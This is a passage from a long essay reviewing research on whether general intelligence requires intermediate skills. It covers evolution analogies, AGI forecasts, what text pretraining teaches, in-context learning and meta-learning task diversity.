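Their updates are reasonable for engineers who can use human text, but they don't apply to a learner that starts without it. GPT-3 shows that an easier path may exist once general intelligence has left a record, but it doesn't show that such paths are common in worlds without such a record. Byrnes's answer to the chicken-and-egg problem has the same limit, because a machine can skip inventing language only if someone else has already invented it.

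### Did selection favour a general ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection "somehow" made our ancestors good at solving problems in general, although few of them faced an engineering task harder than making a spear. Humans have since flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales without evolving to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who move to a new town. One memorises the route to each shop, while the other learns the map, which takes longer to use but also helps with journeys she has never made.

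There is good reason to think that rewarding particular tasks can produce general ability. If an animal needs to learn enough different routes, for example, a map may be more efficient than memorizing each one. But this doesn't show how often selection produces such a map or how varied the tasks must be, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of generality. Crows and elephants also face varied problems and haven't developed science. General intelligence could therefore be either hard or easy to reach, even if the argument is right.

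Hanson has proposed that the brain is general because it contains an unusually large set of mental tools that it can connect in many ways. He compares the brain with the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The excess is wasteful, but it gives the organism many ways to achieve the same result, so blind search is less likely to get stuck. Brains could search for useful combinations of tools through genetic evolution, individual learning and culture. On this account, human ancestors eventually had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy one another's behaviour reliably, and cultural evolution took over much of the search.

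This reading gives intermediate skills the largest role, since evolution must first build each tool, but it also makes any particular tool less critical. Hanson takes recovery from brain damage as support, because a brain with many tools can find another combination when it loses some. But a brain with one flexible learning method would also recover. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues for such a method and describes an experiment in which researchers connected the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex and supported sight, though less well than visual cortex normally does. This result counts against a toolbox of fixed, specialised tools, but it is compatible with tools that can themselves learn.

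### Engineers in place of evolution

Byrnes rejects the idea that machine learning must repeat evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he identifies three features of the analogy: an outer process, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner algorithm; the outer process does most of the design work; and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. He doubts that the development of general AI will have all three.

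He instead compares the genome with the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime with training, and an adult's thinking with the trained model. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. People built aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by breeding flying machines, and they have designed learning algorithms in much the same way.

Byrnes also explains that automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, tend to follow fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on expensive hardware. If each trial took months, an outer search would yield too little information to design a learning algorithm from scratch.

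Byrnes acknowledged that his argument is weakest against a system whose training gives it both extensive knowledge and the ability to keep learning without further changes to its weights. Language models that learn in context do this to some degree. Byrnes doubted that training could produce both abilities in full, because a system that already knows what is in a textbook has less reason to learn from it. But no model can know every document in advance, so learning from the beginning of an unfamiliar text still helps a model predict the end. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he still expected that language models would not reach general intelligence. He cited the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning system, as evidence that a simpler and more powerful algorithm exists. He observed that humans developed farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

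If Byrnes is right, a machine doesn't need to repeat the skills of worms and fish, but some intermediate steps would remain. Some may happen during research, where weaker algorithms earn money or prestige and provide parts for stronger ones. Others happen during the learner's training. Byrnes writes that a capable learning algorithm can still fall short of general intelligence without a suitable reward function and environment, including a culture full of ideas. To reproduce what happens in a human lifetime, a machine would therefore also need what a child gets from other people, or a substitute for it.

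### Consequences for forecasts

Ngo concluded that people should expect general AI to take longer than they otherwise would, because the hard-paths hypothesis is plausible and human evolution can't refute it. This follows only for people who had counted our existence as evidence for easy paths, since the anthropic point removes that evidence without adding any for hard paths.

How much the rarity of suitable environments adds to the computation needed depends on how developers choose among candidates. If a fraction p of candidates would work, and a full attempt in one takes computation C, blind choice takes C/p on average. If one candidate in a thousand is suitable, that is a thousand times what a forecast based only on C would predict. Developers don't choose blindly, however, and they can stop unpromising attempts early. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that developers could also escape some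 of evolution's dead ends by supplying a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

C would be enormous for anyone trying to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they calculated that another century of growth at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap. Better search might reduce this requirement by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, but they found no basis for choosing between these figures. The requirement would be higher if evolution also needed extraordinary luck.

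That estimate has little bearing on forecasts by people who expect engineers to find a shorter route. Byrnes gave a range of "probably 5–25 years" in 2025 and guessed that training a human-level system from scratch might eventually need only about one consumer graphics card. His forecast depends on when researchers discover the right algorithm, which cannot be estimated from evolutionary history. Forecasts based on language models depend instead on how much general ability a learner can get from text people have already written.

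## What unsupervised learning acquires from natural data

A language model begins its training by predicting text. At each point in a passage it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a passage of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

where p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of ½ for that token adds one bit to the sum, and a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten.

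### How one loss covers many tasks

Suppose a web page contains the line "3,482 + 1,597 = 5,079". A model that predicts a four-digit number but can't add spreads its probability evenly over 9,000 candidates, so the answer contributes about 13 bits to its loss. If the model can add, the answer contributes almost nothing. Being able to translate French also helps a model predict a translated sentence, and being able to follow an argument helps it predict the conclusion. The loss formula has no separate term for arithmetic or French, but a model without those skills can't bring the loss as low as a model with them.

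Each skill makes a tiny difference to the total. If a sum like this appears once in a million tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by about 0.000013 bits per token. Memorising the text would lower the loss too, but a model has little room for that. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, so it has to rely mostly on patterns that cover many passages.

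A model may still fail to find a skill that would lower its loss, as the parity problem shows. Text has an advantage over parity because it usually contains easier versions of a hard task. The web has far more short sums than long ones, and a textbook that prints every line of a calculation supplies step-by-step labels much like those in the parity experiments of Wies and colleagues.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, made many researchers take text prediction seriously as a source of skills. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. OpenAI attributed its range of skills to the diversity of those pages, which contained "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". For example, forum users often write "TL;DR" before summarising a long post, and GPT-2 produced a summary when researchers added "TL;DR" after a news article. Those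 summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 did much better at answering questions about a passage, where it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the at least 127,000 training examples available for the test.

### Whether text is free of tasks

GPT-2 learned these tasks without anyone at OpenAI choosing them one by one, but it learned them from web pages that record problems people had already solved. For example, someone had to know how to summarise before a summary could follow "TL;DR". People also filtered the pages, since OpenAI collected those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least a few net upvotes.

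Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe what all such methods need. Data x come from some distribution D, and a task generator G turns each item into an input and a target:

(x<sub>in</sub>, x<sub>tar</sub>) = G(x)

The network then learns to map the input to the target. For text, G can cut a passage at any point and make the next token the target. Choosing the input and target is harder for images. A common method takes two crops of one picture and trains the network to represent them alike, so an engineer must decide which changes to a picture leave its content the same. Dupoux and colleagues observe that D and G both typically require considerable human expertise.

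With text, then, the human contribution is mostly in D, which includes intermediate skills in two forms. Simple abilities such as spelling lower the loss on their own, just as the simpler logic functions in Avida earned energy. The text also demonstrates hard abilities, which nothing in Avida did. Because the text contains these intermediate skills, GPT-2's success is weak evidence that a learner can do without them, though it is good evidence that a designer doesn't have to list the intermediate tasks.

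### Karpathy's "crappy evolution" and Sutton's objections

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution". Evolution builds a great deal into an animal, as with Zador's colts or Karpathy's similar example, a newborn zebra. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating internet documents also gives a model a lot of built-in knowledge and ability, and reinforcement learning can start from there.

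Karpathy's experience supports this. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An untrained agent typed and clicked at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on language models, and these agents work far better. The comparison isn't controlled, because networks have also grown larger and computers more powerful, but the improvement is what one would expect if predicting text teaches an intermediate skill that lets an agent earn rewards.

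Patel objected that evolution gives animals a method of learning, while pretraining gives a model knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for things like in-context learning. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If such a core exists, a model might be able to learn it from data with fewer facts, or none. But Karpathy offers no evidence that a core could have formed without human text.

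Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that Patel also published in 2025, he argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. People have a model of the world, he says, and the language model imitates them. In his view it also has no goal beyond prediction, so no action is better than another. Sutton concludes that pretraining can't supply prior knowledge, because a prior is a first guess at the truth and the system has no way to find out what is true.

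That conclusion seems too strong. A lot of text reports what happened after someone did something, and a model that predicts a laboratory report has to predict the result as well as the prose. Sutton is right that the model can't run the experiment itself, and Dupoux and colleagues note that systems that only observe struggle to tell causes from correlations. Patel also replied that developers can add a goal afterwards, as they did with models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

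Sutton also applies his bitter lesson to pretraining. He accepts that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but he says that researchers who start there become attached to it, and he expects learning from experience to prove more effective again. The success of reinforcement learning on top of language models counts somewhat against this prediction so far.

Sutton and Patel's underlying disagreement is about which base skills matter. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "a small veneer". Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but regards copying as a small addition to trial and error.

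He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His alternative, as The Decoder describes it, is an agent that starts with no knowledge of any particular world and learns only by acting, observing and receiving rewards. This is close to learning from nothing, though the world would still have to reward simpler abilities before harder ones. The research programme has not yet demonstrated general ability.

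### The order in which skills appear

If text supplies a graded series of skills, models should acquire them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They tested copies of each model saved roughly every 20 billion to 50 billion tokens during the first trillion tokens of training. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

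Models learned skills in very similar orders, counting a skill as learned once a model passed 80% accuracy on it. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying came first, followed by changing case, word forms, translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step problems. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, models learned the composite no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both.

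This is the best evidence yet of a common order in pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about prerequisites than it seems. A composite task is harder to pass than its parts even if a model learns nothing new by combining skills. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% mark on each step but not on the whole task. Models also agreed substantially less when Liu and colleagues measured each one against its own best score instead of a fixed mark. All of these models were trained on text written by people, so a shared order may come from the text. One way to test this is to change what models train on first, as *Logic Before Language* (2026) does with formal derivations.

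Another result suggests that combining skills requires some learning beyond the skills themselves. Liu and colleagues used other tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were good when those other tasks included composites, but the average error rose by about 13 percentage points when they were all simple tasks.

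Testing for prerequisites requires changing the training data. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, count skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of both needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. In one test, the model read a shuffled chain of statements, such as "b is the opposite of y", and had to give the value of one letter. Adding examples about the first and second letters in the chain let it learn the third in 36% fewer steps. In another, a model trained on a mixture of Spanish and English questions and answers became better at writing questions in Spanish than a model trained only on that task, even though its training data had a quarter as many examples of the task.

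Some prerequisites were surprising. Models learned the units digit of a sum 32% faster when they also trained on the tens digit, although the units digit doesn't depend on it. Sorting data into sensible-looking categories often didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues sorted one set of instructions by type, nearly every type helped with every other, so there was no order to exploit. When they sorted legal texts by source, almost no source helped with any other. Designers who pick intermediate tasks by intuition may therefore pick badly.

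Chen and colleagues used their measurements to keep adjusting the training mixture towards skills the model hasn't learned yet and skills that help with others. On the letter chains, this method scored about 36 percentage points higher than random sampling. With ordinary web data, a model with 3 billion weights did better after 1 billion tokens of the adjusted mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from all sources. These results show that the right earlier skills save data, but not that the later skills were unreachable without them. The models had also already been pretrained on text.

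### Data that reward learning from context

In-context learning is the acquired skill closest to general cognition, because it lets a model pick up tasks it never trained on. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked which features of the data produce it. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of words. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising labels in its weights.

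In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could copy the answer. Natural text is also bursty, since a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again. To see which method the network had learned, Chan and colleagues tested it on characters it had never seen, with labels assigned afresh for each sequence, so that only a network that used the context could beat 50%.

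Transformers learned from context only when the data were bursty, with the same characters recurring within a sequence, and also contained many different characters. Memorising 100 characters was easy, but with 1,600, each was so rare that looking back at earlier examples in the sequence worked better. Giving a character several possible labels, consistent only within a sequence, also encouraged learning from context. So did using characters in many people's handwriting, which surprised the researchers because it made the task harder. The varied handwriting hindered memorising more than it hindered looking back.

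Networks that became good at using context usually became bad at remembering labels. Both abilities survived together when some characters were much more common than others, with the frequency of the character of rank x proportional to

1 / x<sup>α</sup>

and α close to 1. At that value the commonest character appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve. The network memorised common characters and used context for rare ones.

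These networks acquired the ability to learn from context without being given it as a separate task, because this intermediate skill improved their ordinary predictions. It helped only when the data had particular statistics, and balancing the data would have removed that benefit. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never rose above chance on the new characters, even after a wide search over training settings. The experiment covers a very simple kind of in-context learning. How many different tasks a network must see before it can handle new ones is a separate question about meta-learning.

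### Learning from what a child or a chick sees

An infant's experience is a better test than web data of how much a learner can get from ordinary surroundings. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, gave some 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults.

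The network learned to give matching representations to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and different ones to frames and words that didn't go together. Vong and colleagues then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. On pictures of isolated objects from outside the child's home, the child-trained network scored only about 35%.

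So a learner without built-in knowledge of objects or words can connect some nouns with what they refer to, from a small sample of one child's experience. The words came from adults who already knew the language and tended to talk about whatever was in front of the child, which is a kind of teaching. The researchers also supplied transcripts, so the network didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without any language. The networks reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

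Researchers can control everything a chick sees, whereas children see too much for anyone to record it all. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared networks with chicks that had hatched into a bare chamber where a screen showed a single object. Chicks in such experiments can later recognise the object from angles they have never seen. The researchers built the same chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an agent moving around it would see, and trained transformers on those images to represent views close together in time as similar. The networks solved the same recognition task, so they needed no richer visual surroundings than the chicks did.

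The result weakens the claim that animals recognise objects only because evolution gave them special machinery for it. But the rule that successive views belong together is itself an inductive bias, and one very well suited to a world of solid objects. The networks also needed labelled examples at the end to train a simple classifier, whereas a chick approaches the familiar object without any. Both the child and the chick studies concern recognition, which is still a long way from planning or reasoning.

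### Why observation alone leaves the factors open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot determine which separate factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, really produced them. Researchers had once hoped that a network could discover these factors from enough images without help. A representation that gives each factor its own coordinate is called disentangled, and it would be a useful base skill because a later task often depends on only one or two factors.

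Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose size z<sub>1</sub> and brightness z<sub>2</sub> vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

u<sub>1</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and u<sub>2</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)/√2

The quantities u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. One program could draw images from size and brightness, and another could take u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, convert them back and draw the same images. Both would produce every image equally often, so a learner could not tell from any number of images which pair to use. Yet changing u<sub>1</sub> alters both size and brightness. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, there are infinitely many such mixtures in which every new quantity depends on every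 old one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six leading methods on seven sets of images. The random starting weights and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. A lucky run with poor settings could beat an unlucky run with good ones, and they found no reliable way to tell without labels which networks had succeeded. They also found no clear evidence that more disentangled networks needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

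Unsupervised learning can still succeed if the theorem holds, since a language model can predict text well without giving each factor its own coordinate. The theorem also applies to separate images with independent factors, whereas a learner that moves sees how one view changes into the next. When an animal turns its head, most of what it sees stays the same and one thing changes. In a 2020 follow-up, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of images that share some factors can be enough to recover the factors, even if the learner isn't told which ones are shared. Using such pairs introduces its own bias, the assumption that only a few factors change at a time.

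### Skills without rewards

Some researchers have tried to give agents useful skills before any task exists. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent to behave in many distinguishable ways. The agent receives a random skill number Z, takes actions A and passes through states S, such as positions of its body. Training maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

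The first term measures how much the states reveal about the skill number. The second keeps the agent's actions varied, so that each skill is as random as it can be while remaining recognisable. The third removes credit for skills that differ in their actions without leading to different states. In practice a second network watches the states and guesses the skill, and the agent's reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

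where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the second network can only guess and about 3.9 if it is certain.

Simulated robots that trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards, jump and do flips, although nobody had rewarded any of these. But the skills learned this way need not be useful, because an agent can succeed by holding 50 slightly different poses that the second network can tell apart. To get skills that helped a four-legged robot cross a room, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave the second network only the position of the robot's body, which indirectly built in the information that moving around mattered.

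*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses what such skills can guarantee. It describes each way of behaving by how much time the agent spends in each state. All the achievable combinations form a solid with flat faces, and for any reward that depends on the state, some corner of that solid is optimal. Skill discovery finds corners, but at most as many as there are states. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to fix an action for every state, but skill discovery finds at most ten skills. The best behaviour for some rewards may therefore be missing from the set.

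They also proved a more favourable result. Suppose an opponent chooses the reward after pretraining, and the agent is penalised both for the reward it misses and for how far it has to move from its initial behaviour. Starting from the average of the discovered skills then gives the best worst-case result. This guarantee holds for a learner that knows nothing about its future tasks, but it concerns the distance between behaviours, not the number of attempts needed to learn a new one. It also takes into account rewards that no sensible person would set, so a designer who knows something about the likely tasks can usually do better.

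Later methods build in more knowledge about the world. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine introduced in 2023, rewards skills for reaching states that are many steps apart, so small changes of pose earn little reward. Simulated four-legged and humanoid robots trained with METRA learned varied ways of moving from camera images alone. Distance in time is a more general guide than body position, but using it still reflects a judgement that distant states are worth reaching.

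Dupoux and colleagues propose combining learning by watching with learning by acting. Observation can give an agent compact descriptions of its surroundings, which make trial and error manageable, and action can collect the data that observation needs. A controller would switch between the two. An outer search modelled on evolution would look for that controller and the system's initial state, scoring candidates by how well they learn over a simulated lifetime. As with Grimmer's proposal, someone would have to choose what to simulate.

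## How far meta-learning depends on its training tasks

Someone has to choose what to simulate in the outer searches that Grimmer and Dupoux propose, and a similar choice arises in all meta-learning. Let τ be a task, D<sub>τ</sub> some examples from it, and A<sub>θ</sub> a way of turning examples into predictions that depends on adjustable numbers θ. Meta-learning looks for

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>τ∼p(τ)</sub> [ L<sub>τ</sub>(A<sub>θ</sub>(D<sub>τ</sub>)) ]

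where L<sub>τ</sub> is the loss on further examples of the same task. In words, it minimises the average loss after learning, over tasks drawn from the distribution p(τ).

Training adjusts the parameters θ but not the task distribution p(τ), so someone must supply the distribution. If training could also change p(τ) to lower the loss, it would settle on trivial tasks. A system that selects its own tasks therefore needs a criterion other than lowering this loss.

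### The two loops

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a biologist who discovers a new insect species. She has measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose that the average lengths of insect species follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm.

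In the inner loop, a recurrent network reads the three lengths in turn and predicts the fourth. Its weights stay fixed, so it stores what it learns about the species in its activity. In the outer loop, a computer draws an average length for an imaginary species, generates some insects, and checks how much probability the network gave to each length before seeing it. It then adjusts the weights to raise that probability and draws another species.

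After enough species, the network's predictions closely match those of Bayesian inference, which no other method can beat on average over species drawn in this way. For the three insects above, the best prediction is

(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm

where 43 is the sum of the three lengths, and 9 and 4 are the squares of the two standard deviations. The answer is below the insects' own average of 14.3 cm because most species in training are shorter. If the averages of species had varied by only 0.5 cm instead of 3 cm, the best prediction from the same three insects would be 10.7 cm. The task distribution acts as the learner's prior, and changing it produces a different learner from the same network and the same code.

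Some kinds of meta-learning adjust only part of a learning method, such as the step size or the starting weights of a network that then learns each task by gradient descent. These can work with less varied training tasks because engineers have already supplied a learning rule that works on many problems.

### Tasks that leave something to learn

A large set of tasks does not help if the learner can do them all without learning anything new. If cats are always labelled 1 and dogs 2, the learner can memorise the labels and ignore the examples, much as the networks in Chan and colleagues' experiment memorised characters, but it will then fail on a new animal. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes this problem and points out that most meta-learning methods implicitly depend on tasks that no single model could solve all at once. Researchers usually ensure this by shuffling the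 labels, so that cats are 1 in some tasks and 2 in others.

Labels are easy to shuffle because they are arbitrary, but the right way to steer round a bend isn't arbitrary, so it can't be shuffled as easily. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) says that designing suitable tasks takes a tremendous amount of work and is highly specific to each problem. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* proposes a training method that can use unshuffled tasks, and reports that it does substantially better on them than standard methods. This makes tasks easier to design, but the learner still needs tasks whose examples contain information it couldn't have had in advance.

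### When recall gives way to learning

Researchers can most easily measure how many training tasks a network needs before it can learn new ones when the best possible answers are known. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used one such case, linear regression, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a list w of eight numbers, and the answer for an input x, also eight numbers, is w·x plus random noise. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve, trained a transformer on sequences of up to 16 examples, with each sequence drawn from a single task, and tested it on new tasks from the same curve.

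They compared the transformer with two ideal methods. The first, which is best for the training tasks, is given those tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples so far. The second, ridge regression, is best for new tasks and assumes only that w came from the bell curve.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method that recalls them and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper change when they trained on more sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training made the transformer rely more on recall, while above it the transformer got better at new tasks. More practice on the same limited set of skills can therefore make a learner less general.

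This result qualifies the formula for perfect training, in which a task outside the training distribution gets zero weight. Above the threshold, a perfectly trained network would still recall its roughly 30,000 training tasks and do much worse on new ones than the transformer did. The transformer generalised because training did not reach the lowest possible loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the simpler, more general method. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks, and training it for four times as long did not change the threshold.

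The threshold grew only in rough proportion to the number of inputs, from about 2<sup>14</sup> tasks with 8 inputs to 2<sup>16</sup> with 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A learner therefore does not need training tasks close to every task it will meet, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach broad ability from a limited set of tasks. But all the new tasks were linear, with the same number of inputs and the same amount of noise as in training. When Raventós and colleagues drew w from a different distribution, the transformer learned the best method for that distribution instead, so what it learned depended on the family of tasks the researchers chose.

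In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested whether meta-learning transfers to tasks further from the training tasks. They made each training task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels. Their objective summed the losses on predictions made after zero examples, one example, and so on up to the full sequence.

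When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but still couldn't learn a new one. It needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network before examples improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks, including tasks made from pictures of clothing. The table shows accuracy after 99 labelled examples, where guessing would score 10%. VSML has symmetries built into its design, and the LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network. Both also trained on tasks made from MNIST.

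| Test images | Transformer | VSML | LSTM | Gradient descent from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 79.0% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 68.5% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 54.7% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 24.1% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

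The transformer learned to classify clothing faster than gradient descent did, although it had trained only on digits. Transfer to photographs and house numbers was slight. VSML did better throughout, and Kirsch and colleagues note that built-in structure like VSML's drastically reduces the number of tasks a meta-learner needs. Designers can therefore supply bias through the architecture or the training tasks, and a learner with less bias from one needs more from the other.

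Both experiments trained on many variations of one problem, all about equally hard, rather than on a graded series of skills. Even so, Kirsch and colleagues found that memorising first and generalising later was an important route to success, and that they could make it easier by biasing the task distribution. Memorising may itself have been an intermediate skill that lowered the loss before the network could learn from examples.

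Counting tasks is much harder in ordinary text because nobody knows how to divide a web page into tasks. A test meant to be new may also already be in the training data. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) instead trains on several small datasets, each from a single domain, so that researchers can control what the learner has seen. This makes the evidence cleaner, but also makes the choice of domains more explicit.

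### Billions of tasks in one world

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA, a DeepMind agent, on far more tasks. AdA moved around a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. Each task combined a layout of terrain and objects with a game, which set a goal and hidden rules for what happened when objects came together. AdA had several trials at each task and could remember earlier trials, so it could experiment first and use the results later.

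AdA's score improved with further trials on more than 80% of new tasks drawn from its training distribution. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. AdA started from random weights and used no human demonstrations, so it is some of the better evidence that flexible learning is possible without human data.

But agents of the same size did better when they trained on a larger pool of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 layouts with 50,000 games, giving 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 with 500,000, giving 25 billion. The larger of two agents gained more from the larger pool. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to fitting a small pool too closely, which agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged a small transformer. Making the agent larger helped less when the tasks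 were too simple, even if they were varied.

AdA's failures show more directly that its abilities came from its training tasks. In one hand-written task, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do this but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations helped on some tasks but could not make up for gaps in the training tasks. How long AdA kept improving also depended on training. Agents trained with one to six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials, while agents trained with up to 24 kept adapting for over half an hour.

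AdA also needed something closer to intermediate steps than the regression and image experiments did. An agent trained on tasks drawn evenly from the pool did much worse than one whose tasks were automatically selected to suit its current ability. With selection, simpler tasks dominated early training and harder ones came later, although the selection rule did not directly target difficulty. When trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size, but it overtook that network when it spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a smaller agent that had already learned. That smaller agent had itself started from scratch, so this step required no human help, but the designers had to provide a world with tasks of suitable difficulty.

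### Learned learning algorithms

A learning algorithm written as a short program might transfer more widely than a habit of exploring XLand. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved such programs from empty ones. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answer. The search could insert, remove or change instructions, which used mathematical operations taught by the end of high school. It had no ready-made gradients or neural networks.

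Random search found only one acceptable program in ten million, even for fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient on that problem, and it also solved a harder, nonlinear problem on which random search found nothing. Real and colleagues attribute this to "stepping stones" that evolution can build on, as the organisms in Avida built on simpler logic functions.

In one experiment, the number of tasks determined whether evolution produced a program that could learn. The correct answers for each task came from a neural network with random weights. When the search used only one such network, the evolved programs copied its weights into their own code. When it used many, for example 100, no fixed set of weights could work for all of them, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in a neural network. Raventós and colleagues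 saw the same change from recall to learning in a transformer. In the evolution experiment, though, the researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the program's length to suit the known answer.

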